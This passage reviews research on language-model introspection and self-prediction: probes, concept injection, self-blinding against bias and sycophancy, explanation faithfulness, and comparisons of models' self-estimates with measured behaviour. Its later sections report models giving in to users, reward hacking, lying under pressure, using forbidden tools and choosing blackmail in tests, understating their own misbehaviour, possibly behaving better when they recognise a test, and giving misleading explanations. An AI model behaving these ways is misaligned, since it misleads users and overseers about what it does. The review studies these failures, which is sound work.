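Other studies ask models about their activations, which a user can't see in the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined two such designs in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026). To count a report as introspection, they require it to depend on internal states in a way that cues in the input can't explain. They also require "second-order computation", in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them has changed.

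In the first design, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) train a probe to detect moral violations from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states as it reads short statements such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They label each statement according to its probe score, show the model some labelled statements and ask it to label new ones. Its accuracy is well above chance. Because the labels come from the model's hidden states, this result could suggest that it is reading those states.

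But the model could succeed just by judging whether the statements describe something wrong. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before they trained the probe. The probe's labels still came from the hidden states, but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. However, an arbitrary pattern is also harder to learn from examples, so even a model with limited access to its hidden states might fail. The result shows that the model didn't need this access to succeed originally, but it doesn't show that the model has no access.

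Another version of the design takes its labels from the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The classifiers predicted them about as well as the model did, or better.

They did the same for a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, such as by giving Rome as the capital of France. The experimenters measured how strongly the hidden states favoured the true and the false answer, sorted each strength into one of three levels and asked the model to predict the level. The classifiers received only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about a contradiction.

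| Accuracy | Model's own prediction | Classifier that sees two names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B: true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B: false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B: true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B: false answer | 42% | 50% |

One possible cue is how common a name is, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

The second design is concept injection, which Lindsey developed at Anthropic. Experimenters add to the model's activations a pattern that represents a concept, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. With suitable settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues accept that this design tests privileged access, because the text contains no clue. But they question whether the model detects an intervention in its activations or only that something is unusual.

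In one condition, the researchers injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. They couldn't run this test on the Claude models, so they used two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B. When asked whether there had been an injection, these models often noticed real ones and rarely reported one when nothing unusual had happened. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed, which may be partly because they had no other way to report something unusual.

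When the models could also choose "textual manipulation", they still couldn't tell the two apart. Llama mostly chose injection, while Gemma mostly reported that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B hardly reported anything in either version. The results varied a lot between concepts and depended on the wording of the prompts, so they don't establish what Claude would do. Lindsey suggests a simple anomaly detector might explain his results.

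Singh and colleagues argue that even a model that passed their test might lack second-order computation. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activations exceeded a threshold. It would detect many injections without representing any fact about its own representations. They think settling the question will require evidence about how a model works internally.

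### Knowing oneself without observing oneself

Lindsey interprets the findings of Binder and colleagues, together with those of Song and Mahowald, to mean that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, because each model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think these findings show that a model is aware of its own processing.

Suppose a model has to predict whether it would make the "wealth-seeking" choice in some scenario. It uses its own concept of wealth-seeking, and its own sense of which option is attractive, both to choose and to predict its choice. A different model has learned slightly different concepts, so it predicts the first model's choices less accurately, even after studying thousands of them. The first model can have this advantage without observing what it is doing.

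This interpretation fits both sets of findings. GPT-4o and Llama have different abstractions, so each has an advantage in predicting itself. Two versions of OLMo have nearly the same abstractions, so neither has much of an advantage over the other. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) provides some further support, reporting that a language model trained to interpret activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of the model it interprets.

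So the disagreement is partly about definitions. Lindsey prefers Song and colleagues' definition of introspection to the lightweight one, and would call a model's prediction of its own answers "self-modelling". He counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, and not by way of text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Singh and colleagues likewise accept that a model simulating itself has privileged access, but not that this amounts to second-order computation.

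The definitions lead to different verdicts on the two main examples:

| Definition | Judging one's temperature from a sentence | Predicting one's own short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binder and colleagues | Counts | Counts |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Counts | Depends on whether the answer reflects an internal state |
| Song and colleagues | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the outsider may run the prompt |
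| Lindsey | Doesn't count | Self-modelling |
| Singh and colleagues | Doesn't count | Privileged access, but not introspection |

The choice of word matters little to someone who only wants a correct prediction. If Lindsey is right, asking the model itself works better than asking a very different model, and about as well as asking a near-twin.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adopts the stricter standard, which it calls "strict privileged access", and accepts the temperature results. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

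### Looking for a common cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) look inside a model for the kind of evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character gave random weights to the features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The model was trained only on the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked it to state the weights it used and compared its answers with the weights implied by its decisions.

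The model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately report how it made them. Early in training, its decisions correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its decisions. Later these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to give reports. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the layers that produce verbal reports can use this information only if it appears early enough. In a smaller model, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers also led to better reports.

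They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported, estimating how much each part of the trained addition to each model contributed to decisions and to reports. On a scale where 1 means the same parts matter equally for both tasks, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests that an accurate report and the decision it describes have a common cause. However, every accurate reporter was built on the later stage of the original model and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage, so the difference may partly reflect the longer training.

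A common cause doesn't give the model an advantage over outsiders, because anyone with the training choices could work out the preferences statistically, the same way the researchers inferred the model's own weights from its decisions.

Geiping avoids this problem by asking models about internal states that the text doesn't show. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Geiping trains models to answer questions such as which subnetwork a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". The experimenter can look up the correct answer, and a random guess among 256 subnetworks is right 0.4% of the time. He reports that models can learn to answer several kinds of question about their internal states without losing other abilities. But a layer may send "cat" to the same subnetwork in most sentences, so an outsider could answer from a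 list of words and their usual subnetworks. To show privileged access, a model would have to do better than a predictor that knows only the word and the layer.

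## Predicting the answer to a prompt with one detail changed

In most of the self-prediction experiments so far, the model had to predict its answer to a prompt it had not yet answered. People may also want to know how an answer would change if part of the prompt were different. For example, a company that uses a model to screen job applicants might ask the model whether it would have rejected a woman if it hadn't known her sex. To answer, the model has to set aside a detail it has already read.

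Work on the simpler task predates the training experiments. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as having hypothetical consistency if its answer to "what would your response to this prompt be?" means the same as its actual response. In the paper's test, a model read the start of a text and had to pick out its own continuation from five options. The other four were the original continuation and one from each of three other models.

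Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better. The largest, davinci-003, was right 26–31% of the time on Wikipedia articles and 30–37% on everyday conversations. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on conversations but only 17.9–27.4% on Wikipedia. It may have reached the higher score without predicting its own behaviour, because the other replies came from much weaker models and picking the best-written one would often have been enough.

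If models predict their answers by simulating themselves, as Binder and colleagues suggest, ignoring a detail in the prompt may be harder. If the applicant in the prompt is a woman, the simulation gives the answer for a woman. The model can't delete the word from its input, so it would have to estimate how much the word shifted its answer and correct for that.

### Deciding as if race and gender were unknown

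In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compare this with hindsight bias, people's tendency to misjudge what they would have thought before they learned something. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" was always good for the person. Each scenario had eight versions, combining two genders with four races, and a ninth that left out both details and used "they". The answer to the ninth version, called the blinded answer, is the model's actual decision without information about gender or race.

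The experimenters measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes":

$$r = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

A value of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of "yes", 1.34 to 79% and 3.85 to 98%. The next measure was the average distance between $r$ and the blinded answer under different instructions. In the last condition, the conversation included a version of the scenario rewritten without race or gender, and the model had to answer as if it had seen only that version.

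| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the rewritten scenario | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models' answers were closest to their blinded answers when they had no instruction. When asked directly what they would have decided, Qwen was four times as far off and GPT-4.1 more than twice as far, so both would have made better predictions by repeating their ordinary answers.

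These distances don't show how often a "yes" became a "no". A change from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 to the log-odds but leaves the decision the same. The extra words may also have affected the answers by themselves. The hypothetical question made "yes" much more likely, especially where the blinded answer was "no". Adding that question to the blinded prompts would show how much of the distance comes from the wording.

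The wording was the same for everyone, so it can't explain why answers still differed between groups. Under the first three instructions in the table, both models continued to favour Black people. With the rewritten scenario, group differences were no longer detectable, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. A model can treat groups equally and still predict its blinded answers badly if it shifts everyone's answer by the same amount.

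### The scholarship case

One scenario, about awarding a scholarship, shows the error even if we ignore the blinded answer. Without instructions, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants in all four racial groups, by an average of 0.67 in log-odds. A man's odds of a "yes" were therefore about twice a woman's ($e^{0.67} \approx 1.95$). If a woman had a 50% chance, an otherwise identical man would have had a 66% chance.

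The experimenters then asked what the model would have decided if it hadn't known the applicant's race or gender. Without those details the man and the woman have identical applications, so a correct prediction must be the same for both. But the model's predictions now favoured women, with a difference of −1.95. A woman's odds were about seven times a man's, so if he had a 50% chance, she would have had an 88% chance.

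GPT-4.1 may have been compensating for a bias against women that it assumed it had, although in this scenario it had favoured men only slightly. It could have based that assumption on general knowledge about discrimination. But Christian and Mazor chose the case from 65 scenarios, and the original difference was only 2.3 times its standard error, so some of the reversal could be chance. The later difference was 4.6 times its standard error, which is harder to attribute to chance.

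### Asking a copy that lacks the detail

A model, unlike a person, can consult a copy of itself that hasn't been told the applicant's sex. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model and returns its reply. They call this self-blinding.

The models only sometimes used the tool when it would have helped. When asked what they would have decided without the information, GPT-4.1 called it 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. GPT-4.1's calls never explicitly included the person's race or gender, but 18–33% of them contained gendered pronouns, as did 65–78% of Qwen's. Some calls left out the question.

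To test what the models would do with a correct reply, the experimenters wrote the calls themselves. They showed the model a "yes" from its copy in one run and a "no" in another. If the copy says "yes" with probability $b$, the model's overall probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = b\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says yes}) + (1-b)\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says no})$$

Suppose the copy says "yes" 70% of the time, and the model says "yes" 95% of the time when the copy says "yes" and 10% of the time when it says "no". The model's overall rate of "yes" is then $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.695$, almost the same as the copy's 70%. Both models mostly followed their copies. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than under any other method, and showed no significant bias for or against a group.

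This makes decisions fairer, but it isn't evidence of privileged access, since any other model could read the copy's reply too.

The second set of tests used 60 disputes, for example between neighbours or roommates, and varied which party was the user. Each prompt contained both parties' full accounts, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Qwen's support for a position was higher by 16.1 in log-odds when the position was the user's, and GPT-4.1's was higher by 9.3. When told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know, Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 and GPT-4.1 by 2.5 to 6.6. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9.

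A copy that saw the parties only as, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q" reduced the bias much further, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen the figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they could see the unbiased answer. However, they could also still see the label "my side", which could have kept influencing their answers as before. We can't tell which explanation is right from the difference in how often they followed the copy.

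### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Unlike Christian and Mazor, Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to make these predictions, using edits to real prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the experimenters renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma should therefore answer yes when asked whether renaming the parameters would change its description.

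They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on thousands of such yes-or-no questions about their own responses. Both models became better at predicting the effects of new edits. They also became better at a task they hadn't been trained on, saying whether their answer would change if a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" were removed.

However, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on the new edits just by reading the same conversations. Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access in the crossed comparison mentioned earlier, which used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did find it in earlier work with hints, so the evidence on this task is mixed.

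Models' predictions about removed information also depend on how the question is worded. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that take both images and text what they would answer without one of the two. The original prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input added nothing. Without this remark, the median share of answers that two models expected to change rose from 10% to 32% on one dataset. Across four alternative wordings, their answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 test conditions. These models underestimated the effect of losing information, whereas the models in Christian and Mazor's study moved too far from their original answers.

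### Explanations that help someone else predict

A model's explanation of its decision might also help others predict what it will decide in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. A model makes a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model, the observer, sees the case and the decision and predicts what the first model will decide in a similar case, once with the explanation and once without.

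The similar cases came from real datasets, mostly of patients, employees and bank customers, and usually differed from the original in one or two features. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five observers. If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

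$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested both human and model observers, also had positive results.

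Explanations helped stronger observers less, raising accuracy by about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash but by 11 to 12 points for the three open models. Without explanations, all the observers too often predicted that the decision would change when it didn't, and explanations cut this error by about a third to a half. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting the observers' expectations about models in general.

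Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanation had to come from the model itself by replacing it with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

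About nine tenths of the benefit remained, so most of it didn't require information from the model that made the decision. The other tenth or so was statistically significant in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and longer service, the two models made different predictions. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's decision correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Claude's.

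Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access. But as in Introspect-Bench, the other models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from. With such a record, Claude might have noticed that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to length of service. GPT-5.2 might also emphasise length of service when explaining anyone's prediction about an employee, much like the model that guesses "Fuji" whoever is writing.

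The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. This may overstate the harm, because the observers might all have been wrong without the explanation too.

GPT-5.2 gave one explanation that looks misleading. It had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, against that principle. Explanations helped observers least on moral dilemmas like this, with an average gain of 6%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on these dilemmas was −30%, so observers predicted its answers better without its explanations.

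### Why explanations can help when predictions fail

An explanation can help without containing enough information for an exact prediction. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low. An observer who sees the same applicant with twice the income can reasonably predict approval without knowing the minimum income required, which the model may not know either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit a case so that their own decision would change. The models could do this, but with much larger edits than necessary, and none made edits that were both effective and minimal. Christian and Mazor's measure is similarly demanding because it requires the right strength of preference as well as the right direction.

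The observer also reads the altered case and only has to apply the stated reasons to it, whereas the model in Christian and Mazor's test had to imagine the altered case while the original was still influencing its answer. The observer is also held to a lower standard, since an explanation counts as helpful if the observer predicts better with it than without it.

The two studies also changed different kinds of detail. Length of service is an acceptable reason for predicting that someone will leave a job, so a model is likely to mention it. A model is less likely to mention that it sided with someone because they were the user, and an observer can't account for an influence that the explanation omits. GPT-5.2's explanation about the car failed in this way. But this doesn't happen with every sensitive detail. When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were about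 equally common whether or not the person's sex or race had changed, and more common when education or occupation had.

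## Predicting how often a model behaves in a certain way

In most of the tests so far, a model had to predict its answer to one particular prompt. Developers often want to know something broader, such as how often a model will give in when users object, or break a rule under pressure. In a September 2026 preprint, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations and compared these rates with the models' own estimates. They tested six small and mid-sized models, and also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

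### One evaluation from start to finish

The sycophancy evaluation covers 57 exam subjects, with 20 questions in each. For each subject, it measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. If a model got 16 of the 20 astronomy questions right and then gave up four of those answers, its rate for astronomy would be 25%.

The experimenters then try to predict these rates. In the simplest method, they give the model a description of the situation, including the subject, and ask in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. These predictions were wrong and did not show where Llama was most likely to give in, so they scored zero.

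In a version that gives the model more information, it sees the actual questions with the user's objection and makes a prediction for each one. The average of these predictions is its estimate for the subject. Llama's estimates had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates. For comparison, the experimenters averaged how often the other models gave in on each subject, without using any predictions from Llama. This average had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's rates.

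Even with all 57 subjects, each of these correlations would have a standard error of about 0.13, so one model on one evaluation can't show which method is better. Blandfort and Pawar therefore averaged over 93 combinations of a model and an evaluation. They left out another 15 in which the measured rates were all zero or too noisy to rank.

### More information helps, but not only the model itself

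The experimenters chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and scored the predictions once on another. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured rates:

| What the predictor is given | Whose behaviour the question is about | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| The same description | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
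| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same rates, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | The model that produced them | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The same items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The same items, given to the other models | Each of them about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody is asked | +0.53 |

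When the models had only a description, their reports about themselves were almost useless. The reports improved when the models had their own measured rates in other conditions, such as other exam subjects, and improved further when they had the test items. But Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a model's behaviour from that model's record more accurately than the model itself did.

Claude may simply be a better forecaster. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models predict behaviour from their own records and from each other's. The average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.24 when models predicted themselves and 0.25 when they predicted another model. As in the earlier crossed comparisons, all the models had the same evidence about the target, but here the target had no advantage in predicting itself.

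The +0.35 for other models' answers about themselves is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of the errors in each, so the average can beat a single model even if none of the others would. When Blandfort and Pawar compared models one at a time, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's, which is a tiny advantage instead of a disadvantage.

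The last row isn't a fair comparison with asking the model, because it uses other models' results on the same test. It helps estimate how much a model could know about itself that isn't also true of other models.

### How much is specific to one model

Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. It is below 1 because the measured rates are estimates. For example, a model that gives in 30% of the time in the long run could easily have a measured rate of 20% or 40% over 20 attempts.

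If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.72 and $c$ is 0.9, their ratio is 0.8. The square of this ratio, 0.64, is the share of the reliable variation that the other models' behaviour explains. The remaining 0.36 is specific to the model and is an upper bound on what self-knowledge could add, because the model may be unable to report some of it.

The share is about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects, so a predictor using only what the models have in common could reach $\sqrt{0.96}$, or 98%, of the ceiling. Even perfect self-knowledge could hardly improve on this, so failing to find any is only weak evidence that models lack it. For breaking an airline's rules, the share is about 0.97, and the same kind of predictor could reach only $\sqrt{0.03}$, or 17%, of the ceiling. A model that knew its own tendencies would do much better, so failing to find self-knowledge there is much stronger evidence.

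The table below compares two kinds of prediction from the exact test items, along with the average behaviour of other models.

| What the evaluation measures | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on exam subjects | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Choosing an answer it believes wrong because it earns more points (reward hacking) | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
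| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy) | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Saying something it believes false, under pressure (MASK) | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Using a forbidden tool, under pressure (PropensityBench) | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race (DiscrimEval) | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
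| Breaking the airline's rules for a customer | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die (agentic misalignment) | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked slightly better on average, but almost entirely because of PropensityBench, where models said they would never use the forbidden tool. Both questions average about 0.26 on the other eight evaluations.

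In the two airline tests, where the model-specific share is large (0.97 for breaking rules and 0.69 for passing customers on), the correlation was 0.2 higher when models were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. Self-knowledge would produce such a difference, but this one is probably due to chance, because each correlation is based on only seven conditions and the advantage was absent from the data used to choose the settings. In that data, the models' predictions about themselves scored −0.01 and +0.22, against +0.06 and +0.25 for AI agents in general. The models also saw only the start of each airline conversation, so they had to predict how a long exchange would unfold as well as their own tendencies.

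DiscrimEval is a better test. The model makes a single decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and there are 33 conditions per model, with a model-specific share of 0.76. The two questions did equally well on it, which is the clearest sign in the table that asking about "you" adds nothing.

### What the generic-subject control can rule out

Across all 93 combinations, the model's predictions about itself were 0.03 less accurate than its predictions about "capable AI agents in general", with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to +0.03. Asking about the model itself is therefore likely to have a small advantage, if any.

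In the original prompts, the description of the situation addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI agents in general, so a model might have imagined its own response in both cases. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tested six models again. With the test items included, the correlation was 0.37 for questions about the model itself and 0.38 for questions about AI agents in general. Without them, it was 0.07 and 0.06.

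A model could still use itself as a stand-in for other AI agents, like the model in the earlier example that guesses "Fuji" no matter who is writing. Its answer about AI agents would then contain information about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked them to predict how accurately other named models would answer. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's accuracy (+0.21). The researchers accept this as a kind of privileged information, but not as self-knowledge, because it appears whichever model the question is about.

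If this effect were strong, a model's predictions should fit its own behaviour clearly better than they fit other models' behaviour. In the first part of the data, they fit better by 0.21 on PropensityBench and by 0.17 on exam accuracy. In the final test, the differences were −0.11 on PropensityBench and +0.03 on exam accuracy. The researchers had written down thirteen expected results before the final test, and this advantage was one of three that did not hold up.

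### The signal that remains

A model's prediction can still contain something that other models' behaviour doesn't. To measure this, Blandfort and Pawar used a partial correlation. If $s$ is the model's prediction about itself, $b$ its measured behaviour and $m$ the average behaviour of other models, then

$$r_{sb \cdot m} = \frac{r_{sb} - r_{sm}\,r_{bm}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sm}^2)(1-r_{bm}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation between prediction and behaviour that would arise just because both resemble what other models do. Suppose the prediction correlates at 0.24 with the behaviour and at 0.30 with the other models' average, and that average correlates at 0.53 with the behaviour. The partial correlation is then about 0.10.

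The measured value was +0.12 for predictions from the test items, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.20, so it is unlikely to be zero. But its square is about 0.014, so the predictions explain only 1% to 2% of the variation that other models' behaviour leaves unexplained. Most of this signal came from sycophancy and DiscrimEval. For plain self-reports, the value was +0.04 and could be zero.

The small signal could come from the exam questions rather than from self-knowledge. A question may be confusing in a way that the average of eleven or fewer other models doesn't reflect, and both the model and an outsider could detect this by reading the question.

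A more direct test compares the rate a model predicts for itself with the rate it predicts for AI agents in general. Suppose Llama's rate for itself is the higher of the two in law but the lower in physics. If the difference reflects self-knowledge, Llama should give in more often than other models in law and less often in physics. The six models showed no such pattern. The correlation was −0.03 with the original descriptions and +0.05 with the third-person ones, and both intervals included zero.

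### A bias in the model's favour

Models gave more favourable estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower without the test items (interval 11 to 19) and 9 points lower with them. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher without the items.

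The next table shows how far the estimates made without test items were from the measured rates. Negative numbers mean the estimate was too low.

| Error in percentage points | About itself | About AI agents in general | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
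| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |

Models' more flattering estimates of themselves aren't always less accurate than their estimates for AI agents in general. On reward hacking, their estimates for themselves were about right on average, while those for AI agents in general were far too high. Across all the evaluations, the typical error was almost the same for both questions, at 25 points for the model itself and 27 for AI agents in general, or 23 and 24 with the test items included. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, with the test items, as the best-calibrated form of the question. Its average error is the closest to zero, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, and its individual estimates are no closer to the truth.

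They made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it was not one of the claims they had fixed in advance. But the shift is consistent across the six evaluations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

One cause may be that "In how many would you do this?" can sound like a question about policy, to which "none" is a natural reply, while the same question about AI agents sounds like a request for an estimate. Someone who says they would never lie may similarly be stating a principle instead of making a forecast. Without the test items, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0%, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents.

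If the models knew their real rates but avoided admitting them, a less direct method might reveal them. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique in which the model sees a list of behaviours and gives only the number it would do. They compared the average counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. If the average is 2.3 with it and 2.0 without it, the implied rate for that behaviour is 30%. Rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour.

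Some answers became less accurate when the prompt explained exactly what the test measured. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of how often it would reward hack fell from 75% to 0% once the prompt described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points.

On PropensityBench, every model gave the same denial, whatever it did in the test. The models that the researchers could score used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time. GPT-5.5 never used it in the ten final test conditions, so its denial was correct there. But a correct denial isn't evidence of self-knowledge if the model would have given it anyway. GPT-5.5 is also left out of the average correlation, which includes only models whose behaviour varied between conditions. The study therefore mainly tests whether models know in which conditions they misbehave more, rather than whether they misbehave at all.

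### No clear improvement in frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar compared the smaller models with the frontier ones on the four evaluations that use only short text exchanges. The frontier models' plain self-reports were better by 0.02, but the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17. Since the average for all models was only 0.04, an improvement of 0.17 would be substantial. It is still unclear from this comparison whether self-knowledge improves with scale.

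Across the twelve entries, accuracy on exam questions had a correlation of 0.48 with the quality of self-reports, but this could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.12$). The entries cover only nine different models, because each frontier model appears twice. When the models were shown the test items, the correlation was only 0.04.

With reasoning switched on, the frontier models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did become better at predicting their own behaviour from the test items, but they improved even more when asked about AI agents in general. This suggests that reasoning helped them work out how an AI assistant would respond to the items.

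Some frontier models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose blackmail, leaking or letting someone die in the agentic misalignment scenarios. If they behaved well because they recognised the scenarios, their measured rates don't show what they would do in ordinary use. The experiment would then count a model's correct report of its behaviour in ordinary use as wrong. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't check for this. They point out that, apart from this problem, public evaluations should make prediction easier, since models may know them from training.

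### Training a model on its past behaviour

A model that doesn't know how often it behaves in a certain way might learn this from a record of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models and yes-or-no questions on 151 topics. They measured how often each model answered yes, then showed it a few questions on one topic and trained it to state how often it says yes to questions like these. They adapted this method from one that Binder and colleagues used for single answers.

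The main score separates what a model endorses from its tendency to say yes. Answering "yes" endorses a behaviour on some questions, and answering "no" endorses it on others. A model that endorses the behaviour 80% of the time on the first kind of question and 50% on the second has a gap of 30 points. Models have similar overall rates of agreement but different gaps, so predicting the gap requires information about the particular model.

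Training also changed the gaps. After training, the researchers therefore compared each model's predictions both with its new behaviour and with the old behaviour it had learned from. These are the correlations on 40 topics that the training had left out:

| | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
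| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
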